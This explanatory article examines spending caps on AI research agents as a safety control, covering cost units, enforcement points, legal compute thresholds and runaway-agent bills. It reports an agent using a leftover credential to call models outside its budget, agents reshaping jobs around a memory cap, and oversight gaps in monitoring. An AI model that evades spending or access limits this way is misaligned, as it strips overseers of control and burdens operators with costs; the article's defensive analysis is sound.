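# Budget limits on automated AI training as a safety control

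## What is a budget limit on automated training, and what is it meant to prevent?

A budget limit on automated training is a cap on the money, chip time or computation that an AI system may use to train AI models, including its own successor. Leading AI companies now hand much of their research to AI agents, which can run experiments around the clock at the company's expense. A cap can keep that spending predictable. It might also slow the growth of dangerous capabilities, but that is much harder to achieve, and a limit that works well for one aim can fail at the other.

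### Training runs and the agents that start them

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a training run, software shows the model a batch of examples, measures how far its answers are from the desired ones, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers build a model with one very large run on text (pretraining) and then refine it with smaller ones (post-training).

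The arithmetic takes compute, a term for either the computing work AI chips do or the chips available to do it. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, which are single floating-point operations such as one multiplication, or in accelerator-hours, each of which is one AI chip in use for one hour. Compute is expensive, and the supply of chips is finite. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as the 2012 model that made the current approach popular.

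Until recently people chose and started these runs themselves. A research agent is an AI system that plans and runs such experiments with little human direction. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment for these agents. The agent works in a small workspace without AI chips and uses outside services to train and test models. It reads records of where the target model fails and proposes a change, such as new training data or a rewrite of the harness, the software through which a model uses tools and acts. Then it trains a candidate, tests it, reads what went wrong and decides what to try next. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research as a whole into much the same stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

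In one RSIGym run, an agent powered by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried to make a smaller model better at fixing software bugs. An early trained version garbled the commands for calling tools. The agent diagnosed the fault and trained a later version on 227 recorded attempts. That version scored 60% on a practice set, compared with 34.4% for the original weights with the same harness.

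An agent can use simulation to generate material for a model to learn from. Each simulated attempt by a model at a task is called a rollout. An agent might have a strong model attempt a programming task hundreds of times in sandboxes, which are computers isolated so that code run on them can't affect anything outside, and keep the successful attempts as synthetic data for training a weaker model. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces its own rollouts, and its weights are adjusted according to the rewards they receive. In an older variant called self-play, a model improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero did in 2017. AI can also generate the simulated environments. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 workshop where an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about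 a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone.

This simulation uses compute in addition to the training itself, so a budget that covered only training runs would miss part of the spending. In RSIGym, one account pays for rollouts, running the target model and training. Each service meters spending by checking the balance before it acts and recording the cost afterwards. The budget is a hard cap, so once the money runs out, any training run in progress stops and the agent can't start anything else that costs money. A spending alert would only send a notice when spending passed a threshold, without stopping the work.

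### How much AI research is automated now

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure, covered in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, depends on how Anthropic defines leading. Anthropic used the 0-to-5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty research tasks modelled on an American database of occupations. At level 3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Level 5 is autonomous work with little or no human involvement. Anthropic found no level 5 work in any area it measured, although more than 90% of the total was at level 3 or 4.

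These ratings warrant some caution because Epoch AI called its own a first attempt and quite subjective, and Anthropic was rating itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. The share of work that is automated also doesn't measure how much automation contributes to progress. As automation advances, the tasks that resist it take up more of the researchers' effort and increasingly determine how fast research moves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes this point about the company's own numbers.

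By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide what to scale up or pause. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

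Choosing the next experiment has seemed to be the part of AI research that most needs a human, but that may change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

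### The unexpected bill and the oversight gap

Accidental overspending is the simpler harm. Agents work overnight and run several jobs at once, and they are costly even when nothing goes wrong. Model use by the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, comes to more than $600 a day at list prices, and at the 90th percentile it exceeds $7,000. Suppose an agent assumes a training run crashed by chance and keeps restarting it. If each attempt costs $40 and takes ten minutes, the agent spends $240 an hour, or $14,400 between six on Friday evening and six on Monday morning. A hard cap of $500 would stop it after the twelfth attempt, two hours in, whereas an alert would not stop it if nobody was in the office to respond.

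The other harm is that AI capability may grow faster than people can check it or respond to it. Toner and colleagues split this into a loss of understanding and a loss of time. As AI systems do more of the research, people can readily follow fewer of the results, and competition between companies leaves less time to review them. Faster progress also shortens the period in which researchers, executives or governments could notice a dangerous ability and act. The extreme case is a software feedback loop, in which AI improves AI software and the improved software speeds up further improvements, without any new chips. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 of an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The workshop's participants disagreed widely about how likely such an outcome is, and some expected progress to level off much earlier, but they broadly agreed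 that it is possible and worth preparing for.

Chan and colleagues make the problem more measurable by defining the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which human staff would not tolerate. It can also widen the gap because the volume of code and experiments grows, each decision matters more, and researchers who no longer do the work by hand lose the intuition that lets them spot errors. Much depends on whether researchers spend the hours that automation frees on checking or on further capability work.

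According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Automated monitors screen every action. A second automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. This may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it means that people rely on machines to select what they review. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

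A cap can limit spending without closing the oversight gap. Meng and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 a budget of $500 for each of five improvement projects, and it spent $1,910 of the $2,500 total. The model it was improving went from 17.67% to 50.33% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and from 31.67% to 97.78% on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The $500 limit did not keep the model's abilities roughly where they were.

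The example is limited because the target was a small open model, weaker than the agent working on it, so the result did not advance the frontier of AI. The agent could also test against the same tasks during development, which probably inflated the scores, and part of the gain came from better harnesses rather than from training. Spending money on training also does not reliably improve a model. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a related experiment, another agent had $2,000 and 20 hours to improve a model that was already capable. The agent revised its synthetic data over seven training attempts and spent about $739, but never got the model back to the 33% it had scored before any of this training. A dollar limit sets the maximum spending quite precisely, but it is much less useful for predicting how capable the resulting model will be.

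### From Bostrom's "stunting" to limits on companies and countries

The idea of limiting an AI by restricting its resources is older than research agents. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed four methods of capability control, which limit what an AI can do rather than shape its goals. John Danaher described them that year in an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. Boxing cuts the AI off from the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Tripwires shut the project down if tests or detectors find a warning sign. Stunting handicaps the system itself with slow hardware, little memory or restricted data.

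Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting, which means weakening an AI. Too much stunting makes the AI just another dumb piece of software, and with too little the AI may overcome the handicap. A training budget poses the same dilemma, but it restricts what the agent can build without making the agent less clever. The agent can still think hard about how to spend its allowance. In RSIGym, that thinking did not even count against the $500 budget, because Meng and colleagues billed the research agent's running costs separately.

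*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, raises another objection, that boxing, stunting and tripwires only stall a dangerous system, and an unconstrained AI can overtake the controlled one as soon as someone else is less careful. The notes compare these methods to slowing AI research in general, which helps while people look for a better solution but is not itself a solution. The strength of this objection depends on who the limit applies to.

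A spending limit on each agent's run is the natural way to prevent a runaway bill, but it doesn't limit the number of runs. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 concurrent agents had its own $500 allowance, the company could spend $15 million without any agent exceeding it.

A limit on a company would cover all the compute it uses to improve its AI, including failed runs and data generation. The total matters because companies can move compute between models. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and confined work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, leaving the company's total for this kind of training nearly unchanged. A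 cap on the total would stop that kind of shift, but it would also restrict safety research unless that research were exempt. At Anthropic, safety work took about 6% of AI research compute in a sample week in July, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That figure is conservative because work that served safety and capability equally was counted as capability.

A limit can restrain less careful competitors only if it applies to an industry or a country, and even then it binds only those the rules cover. Such a limit also needs a government willing to impose it. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a broader slowdown in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

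## Should the limit be set in money, chip time or computation?

A company that wants to avoid an unexpected bill should set its limit in dollars. Dollars work less well for slowing the development of dangerous capabilities, because the amount of computation they buy changes from year to year, and a company that owns its chips can keep training while spending little new money. Accelerator-hours and FLOP track the amount of computation more closely but are harder for outsiders to check. The effect of a limit in any unit also depends heavily on which work counts towards it, because the final training run is often a small part of the total.

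### What an automated training project pays for

The final training run produces the weights that a developer releases. A project also pays for experiments, failed runs, rollouts and other simulations, training data generation, and evaluations of each candidate. If a research agent is in charge, the project also pays to run the model that plans the work.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research compute spending went on the final runs of released models. At OpenAI, the share was 9.6% of about $5 billion in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, it was 12.3% of $216 million and 22.6% of $141 million over twelve months in 2024 and 2025, so the low share doesn't seem to depend on company size. These figures are rough, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training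 cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Companies rarely disclose how the rest of their research compute spending divides among experiments, rollouts and data generation.

Research compute is only part of what an AI company spends. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses of roughly $9.7 billion.

Small projects run by agents have more detailed records. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten research agents the same base model and asked each to turn it into a useful assistant. Each agent had 1,000 accelerator-hours, $300 to cover its own inference and 144 hours of elapsed time. GPT-6 Astra produced the best assistant and used 761 accelerator-hours. By its own account, the jobs that produced the final weights took 8.7 of those hours, or about 1%. It also tested and rejected alternatives,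 and it retrained from the start after finding test questions in its data. In a second round, the agents used feedback from people who had tried their models. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reported about 55 accelerator-hours of training in that round and 175 of evaluation, so evaluation used about three times as much accelerator time as training.

Thinking cost much less than chip time. Over both rounds, the ten agents used 9,785 accelerator-hours and $1,591 of thinking. Huang and colleagues' estimate of what the study would have cost on rented chips implies a price of about $3.20 an hour. At that price, the chip time was worth around $31,600, and thinking made up 5% of the total. Thinking's share varied from under 1% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash to about a quarter for Grok 4.7.

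The agent's thinking may not remain a small share of the cost. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. If thinking becomes a large part of the cost, a budget that excludes it will cover less of the total. Meng and colleagues' $500 budgets excluded both the agent's thinking and the final evaluation.

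### Five units compared

The table compares five possible units. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

| Unit | What it measures | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | The price of the work | Anyone with the invoices, such as an auditor | Price changes, and work on chips the company already owns |
| Accelerator-hours | How long jobs hold AI chips | The operator of the cluster or cloud, from its job logs | The speed of each chip, and whether it is busy |
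| FLOP | Arithmetic operations | The developer; outsiders can estimate it from job logs or the model's design | The quality of the data and algorithms |
| Tokens | Text going into and out of a model | The company that runs the model | The size and ability of the model behind each token |
| Elapsed time | Hours on the clock | Anyone who knows when the run began | The number of chips working at once |

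A limit set in accelerator-hours needs a correction for chip speed. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, so an hour on a GB300 provides about as much computation as eight days on a P100. Analysts often convert different chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia's widely used H100s.

Another difficulty is that jobs need more than AI chips. Partway through the first round of RSI Arena, activity on the shared cluster fell sharply because some jobs had reserved so much ordinary memory that others couldn't start, even though chips were idle. Reserving memory didn't count against the agents' budgets. On one machine, MiniMax M3.1 Flash ran four one-chip jobs that each held 120 gigabytes, which left four more chips unused and blocked another agent's job. Huang and colleagues then capped memory at 64 gigabytes per chip.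 One minute later, Grok 4.7 switched its test jobs from one chip with 80 gigabytes to two chips with 120, so it now had to use some of its budget on a second chip to get that much memory.

FLOP avoids the problem of chip speed, but an outsider usually has to infer it. Denain and Wu connect FLOP to money with this formula:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per accelerator-hour

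Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the H800, an Nvidia chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. An inspector who had only a log of one million H800-hours could therefore estimate only that the developer had performed between 5.3 × 10²³ and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation is lower still in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating rollouts, and in experiments, where chips wait between jobs. A FLOP limit therefore restricts both comparatively little, because they use more chip time per operation.

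Tokens suit the agent's thinking and its rollouts, but a token count is a poor guide to cost unless the limit also specifies the model. In RSI Arena, Grok 4.7 used up its $300 after 4,255 calls to its model, with 42 hours and 698 accelerator-hours left. MiniMax M3.1 Flash spent $16 and submitted more candidate models than any other agent. A dollar limit on thinking also loosens quickly as prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

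Elapsed time is the easiest unit to check, but it is also the weakest limit, because a developer can do more training in the same time by using more chips at once. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Epoch AI found separately that training time has grown by only about 1.4 times a year, so more and faster chips account for most of the increase in compute. Elapsed time also includes time when no training is happening. One of Kimi K3's jobs in RSI Arena waited almost 31 hours for eight free chips.

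A limit can combine several units. Each RSI Arena agent had three separate caps and had to stop when it reached any one of them, so Grok 4.7 could not trade its spare chip time for more thinking. A single dollar budget covering both would allow that trade. This makes better use of the money and is enough for a company worried about its bill. If the aim is to limit training, a separate cap on chip time is stricter, because money saved on thinking can't be spent on more training.

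### What a $10 million cap buys after four years

Suppose a company limits an automated training project to $10 million a year and never revises the figure. If the price of computation halved every two years, the same sum would buy four times as much after four years.

The current trend is somewhat faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023 after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. Without adjusting for inflation, the growth is 45% a year, so the $10 million cap would buy about 4.4 times as much performance after four years. If the cap rose with inflation, it would buy 4.9 times as much. The estimate is quite uncertain, and Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% a year gives 3.4 to 7.6 times for the inflation-adjusted cap.

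At $2 per accelerator-hour and 25% utilisation, both within Denain and Wu's ranges, the $10 million buys five million hours, or about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Four years later, the same sum buys almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

These figures use purchase prices and the chips' theoretical top speeds. Renters have recently seen the opposite trend. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). A $10 million cap therefore allowed 28% fewer hours in March than in October. Prices kept rising, and by October 2026 the newer H200 cost 160% more to rent than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

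IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that contract prices for two of Nvidia's latest chips fell 10% in November, while Elon Musk said that large, well-connected blocks of chips were getting much more expensive. Frontier training needs these large blocks. A dollar cap can therefore tighten for a year or two during a shortage even if it loosens over a decade, and whoever sets the cap can't control which happens.

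Better price data would at least make it easier to check the conversion from dollars to chip-hours. In December 2026 S&P Global Energy announced daily reference prices for renting four Nvidia chip models in the United States. An auditor could compare a company's claimed costs with these prices instead of relying on its invoices. However, the reference prices cover publicly available capacity. Most rentals are private contracts of six months or more, and the parties seldom publish their prices.

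Prices would not affect a cap set in FLOP, but better algorithms would still loosen it, as they would a cap in any unit. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates the effect of hardware prices on how many operations a dollar buys from the effect of algorithms on how much performance those operations produce.

### Chips that a company already owns

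A spending cap limits computation only if more computation means more spending. This is true of rented chips, but most of the spending on owned chips comes before the first run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

A cap of $1 billion a year on new spending would let the owner of such a data center run it at full capacity all year, but a competitor renting the same capacity would reach the cap in just over five weeks. That estimate assumes about 480,000 chips, scaled up from SemiAnalysis's figures for smaller clusters, and the $2.35 an hour that an older H100 cost to rent in March. At the prices of newer chips, the competitor would reach the cap sooner.

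Companies can also free their own chips for training by renting others for other work. In December 2026, Musk asked to rent capacity for answering users of the chatbot Grok, so that all the capacity at his company's Colossus 2 data center that was not rented out could go to training. Because the new expense would be for serving customers, training would expand without any new training expense, and a cap on training spending might not count the increase.

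A limit set in money can count owned chips at the price of renting them, which can greatly change the total. The RSI Arena study used about 13,000 accelerator-hours and spent about $5,000 on model calls and other expenses. With the chips counted at cloud prices, the total comes to about $47,000. Published accounts do not always include owned chips. Z.ai's disclosed spending on research compute covers fees to outside providers but not the hardware it owns, so its true total may be higher than the figure Denain and Wu used. For a capability limit, counting accelerator-hours is simpler, since a job takes the same number of hours whoever owns the chips.

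### Thresholds in law

Several laws already use FLOP or dollar figures to decide which developers have extra duties, but none caps the amount of training. A developer that crosses the threshold may have to test its models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but it can still train a model ten times larger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, recommends treating a compute threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny and updating it over time, because training compute is a reasonable early sign of what a model can do but doesn't measure risk.

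The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The $10 million project above would start at less than half this threshold and pass it in a little over two years without a larger budget.

American laws have mostly combined a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with an amount of money. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models above that threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. Its successor, SB 53, in force since January 2026, keeps the FLOP threshold but drops the training cost, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered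 developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but later amendments replaced this with the same $500 million revenue test.

Revenue is easier to verify than compute costs because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to investors, but it is a poor guide to how much training a company does. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no sales could train a very large model and still escape the heaviest duties.

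SB 1047 shows how a cost test can lead to disputes. It valued training at average cloud prices when the run began, which allowed it to price runs on chips the developer owned but made the result depend on the rental market. On H800 chips at 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million accelerator-hours. At the H100 contract prices that SemiAnalysis recorded, that run would have cost $191 million in October 2025 and $264 million five months later. Over a longer period, falling prices would have weakened the law. If prices followed Epoch AI's trend, a run that initially cost $225 million would cost less than $100 million in a little over two years and no longer be covered by the bill, although the model would be just as capable.

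FLOP tests also raise a dispute about which work to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU counts all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but its definition doesn't mention experiments or abandoned runs.

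For a research agent, the total depends heavily on which computation is counted. GPT-6 Astra's project in RSI Arena used 8.7 accelerator-hours if only the jobs behind the final weights count, and 761 if everything does. A government that turned one of these thresholds into a cap without changing what it counts might leave most of the research unrestricted. Proposals to limit a company's total research compute need a much wider definition of what counts.

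Agents that improve a model in many small steps make the counting even harder. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An agent could make hundreds of updates, each below that threshold. SB 53 handles this better because it counts the compute for a developer's later changes towards the same total as the original run.

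## How is a limit enforced while an agent is running?

The most dependable way to enforce a limit is to route every request that costs money through software that the agent can't change and that refuses any request the remaining budget can't cover. Budget alerts in a cloud account are much weaker, because the billing data behind them can be a day old and an agent can spend tens of thousands of dollars in an hour. Even the software check can fail when many jobs start at once, unless the system reserves money for each job before it begins.

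### RSIGym's budget, step by step

In RSIGym, the platform holds the logins for the compute providers. The agent gets a single platform key, which identifies its run and gives it access to five services: model training, inference, stronger models for rollouts, evaluation and sandboxes.

To train a candidate model, the agent sends the training service its data, settings and key. The training service checks the key with a central authorization service, which stores the key's permissions and remaining budget. If the key doesn't allow this kind of training, or the budget has run out, the training service refuses the request. Otherwise training starts in the background, and the agent receives a reference for the job so it can continue with other experiments. When the job ends, the training service reports the cost and the authorization service records it in an itemised ledger. If the budget runs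 out during training, the platform stops the run.

Permissions can be specific. A key might allow rollouts from only one of the stronger models, or fix the training settings so that the agent can change only the data. They could also block an agent from using an expensive model it doesn't need.

The agent sees the cost of every call and the accumulated cost of a training run in progress, and it can check its balance at any time. It needs this information because Meng and colleagues wanted it to decide for itself how much to spend on data, training and testing. The services also keep their own records of the data, logs and costs, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

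Meng and colleagues added a second AI agent that watched each run as it happened and reported anything odd. It caught Claude Opus 5 using a credential left in its workspace to call models outside the budget, and the researchers stopped that run. The budget check could not have caught this, because the calls never reached it.

### Fifty jobs and ten dollars

A system that checks an agent's balance before a job starts but charges for the job only when it finishes can let the agent overspend. Suppose an agent has $10 left and submits 50 jobs at once, each of which will cost $20. The system checks only that the balance is above zero. No job has finished, so the recorded balance is still $10 at every check, and all 50 jobs start. They cost $1,000 in total, $990 more than the agent had.

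Comparing the balance with the price of each job would prevent this case, but the agent could still overspend by starting many jobs at once. If it had $20 left, each of the 50 jobs would be affordable on its own, so all of them would start. Research agents are especially likely to overspend this way because running many experiments in parallel is one of their main advantages.

A system that can stop jobs partway through will overspend less. If each of the 50 jobs takes an hour, together they spend about $17 a minute. A system that updated the balance every minute and stopped everything at zero would overspend by less than $7. This works only if the system can measure a job's cost before the job finishes, and some requests can't easily be interrupted. OpenAI warns customers with a shared pool of credits that requests already in progress may be charged after the pool is empty, leaving a small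 negative balance.

A safer method is to reserve the maximum cost of each job in advance. The system then works with this figure instead of the recorded balance:

Available balance = budget − recorded costs − money reserved for unfinished jobs

A job can start only if the available balance covers its maximum cost. The system has to check the balance and reserve that amount in a single step, so that two jobs can't claim the same money. When the job ends, the system charges the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation. None of the $20 jobs would start with $10 left, and only one would start with $20 left.

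The job must be unable to exceed its maximum cost, because a job that can exceed its estimate can overspend. For a request to a language model, the maximum is the price of the input plus the price of the longest reply the request allows. For a training run on rented chips, it is the number of chips times the time limit times the hourly price per chip, and the system must end the run when the time is up.

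Reservations leave money idle. Suppose an agent has $500, and its jobs usually cost $8 but could each cost up to $20. It can start only 25 jobs at first, because they reserve the whole $500, although they end up spending $200. The remaining $300 covers reservations for a second batch of 15 jobs, the third batch has nine, and so on. The agent needs eight batches to complete 61 jobs, and it can't use the last $12 because another job would need a $20 reservation. Without reservations, all 61 jobs could have run at once for $488.

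In this example the agent loses little money but a lot of time. A company that only wants to avoid an unexpectedly large bill might reasonably accept a small overshoot in return for faster work. Reservations make more sense for a limit on dangerous training, since a refund can correct an overcharge but can't undo a training run. Reservations also need an expiry time, because a job that crashes without reporting back would otherwise tie up its share of the budget indefinitely.

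### Four places to put the check

A limit is easiest to put in the agent's own program, which can count steps or tokens and stop at a set number. The program can also stop at a sensible moment, such as after saving its results. But the count may reset when the program restarts, two copies of the agent may each count only their own usage, and an agent that can edit its own code can also change the limit.

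AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends enforcing budgets outside the agent's control loop. This is usually done in a gateway, a program that relays the agent's requests to models and tools. A misleading prompt might cause an agent to ignore its budget, but it would not change the gateway's rules.

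The guide suggests separate limits for each cycle of the agent's reasoning, each task and each day. A limit per cycle can catch a loop early, while a daily limit catches high spending spread over many ordinary-looking tasks. AWS also recommends slowing requests down as a daily budget runs low, and abruptly cutting off only sessions that are clearly out of control. It advises capping the agent's memory too, because each call to the model is billed for all of the agent's working text. A long session can therefore become steadily more expensive even if the agent does the same amount of work at each step.

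A gateway needs accurate prices to enforce a budget. The documentation for Oceans LLM, a small gateway project, describes a ledger in which only requests with a known price count towards the budget. If the price list lacks a new model, an agent could use that model without the spending counting towards its limit. Refusing requests with no known price would prevent this, but it would also block new models until their prices were added.

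A gateway also can't do much about training on chips that a company owns, where there is no charge for each request. The cluster scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, is a better place for that limit. On many clusters, users have to specify a job's chips and time limit before it starts, so the scheduler can calculate the most compute the job could use. A job limited to eight chips for ten hours can use at most 80 accelerator-hours.

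Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, can give a group of users a fixed allowance of chip time and kill the group's running jobs when the allowance runs out. A stricter setting starts a job only if the remaining allowance covers the job's full time limit. This is the reservation method, applied to chip time instead of money. If the aim is to slow the growth of capabilities, the scheduler is probably the best of the four places for a limit, because it controls the training itself and the limit doesn't depend on chip prices. But the company that wants the training usually runs the scheduler too.

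The fourth place to enforce a limit is the cloud account. A limit there covers everything the customer buys from that provider, including machines that an agent starts without going through the gateway. Its main weakness is delay.

### How late the cloud bill arrives

The providers use "budget" to mean very different things. The table compares their main controls, based on AWS's advice on budgets, Microsoft's *Tutorial* for its Azure cloud, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and *Disable billing usage with notifications*, and OpenAI's *Spend limits*.

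| Control | What happens at the limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | The customer gets a notice and work continues | Billing data updates at least once a day |
| AWS budget action | AWS can stop selected machines | The same as for the alert |
| Microsoft Azure budget | The customer gets a notice and work continues | Costs typically appear after 8 to 24 hours, and Azure checks budgets every 24 hours |
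| Google Cloud spend cap | New use of one service in one project pauses | Shorter than for the bill, but not instant |
| Google Cloud billing shutdown | Every service in the project ends | Depends on a delayed budget notice |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | OpenAI refuses further requests | Short, with a slight overshoot possible |

On Azure, a notice could arrive almost two days after the spending if the cost takes 24 hours to appear and just misses the daily check. AWS warns that a customer's costs may pass the threshold before it can send an alert, and may keep rising afterwards. An AWS alert based on actual spending goes out only once per budget period. If an agent triggers the alert on the third of the month and someone fixes the problem, a second runaway on the twentieth would not trigger another.

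AWS budget actions can stop machines, but other automation can undo this. Many customers use auto-scaling, which keeps a chosen number of machines running. If a budget action stops one, auto-scaling restarts it or launches another. To prevent this, the customer needs a second action that removes the permission to launch machines.

Google Cloud's spend caps come closer to a hard cap. They use quick estimates based on list prices, because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear. Each cap covers one of four eligible services, including Google's Gemini models and its platform for building agents. Requests in progress run to completion, and the customer pays for any overshoot. Machines and storage the customer has already set up also keep running and adding to the bill. A spend cap could therefore stop an agent from making more calls to Gemini, but it would not stop a training run on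 machines the agent had already rented. The cap also resets each month, so an agent stuck in a loop on the 31st could start spending again on the 1st.

A customer who wants everything to stop when costs pass the budget can set up a small program that disconnects the project from its billing account. Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* supplies the code but warns that spending may still exceed the budget, because the notice that triggers the program arrives late. Anyone with a fixed sum to spend should therefore set the budget below it. The Python version of the code starts in simulation mode. Unless the customer changes one setting, the program logs that it has disabled billing but leaves everything running.

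OpenAI now has hard limits, but its monthly project budgets previously did "not enforce a hard cap on spending", according to an earlier notice quoted in a post in the OpenAI community forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*.

### What runaway agents have spent

A day's delay is too long for an agent that makes several paid requests a second. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a September report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

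*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that sorted out discrepancies in a ledger for a global financial-services provider. The tool it used to format entries failed on a corrupted one, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. No attacker was involved. Each call cost about $3.30, so a hard cap of $500 would have stopped the agent after roughly 150 calls, probably in less than a minute. A limit on failed attempts might have stopped it sooner, and the staff would have learned more about what was wrong.

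Another agent overspent because it misjudged the size of its task. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that in May 2026 someone gave an agent full access to an AWS account and asked it to scan DN42, a hobbyists' computer network. The agent decided it needed five large machines with 48 virtual processors each. It submitted its setup instructions repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole system. The owner found out a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

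Stolen credentials can have the same effect. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took its access keys and used them to run Claude models, and the agency received a $14,000 charge for a single day. The agency had built a chatbot to use a cheap model, but its keys gave access to all the models on the service.

Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, argues that existing controls could have prevented both losses. An account rule can block the agent from starting large machines, whatever its budget, and a company can restrict a key to the one model an application uses. Companies can also monitor activity as well as spending. AWS's activity log records the launch of a machine within minutes, while the cost takes about a day to appear in the billing data. An alert on the launch of any large machine would have given the owner of the DN42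 agent a chance to intervene the same day.

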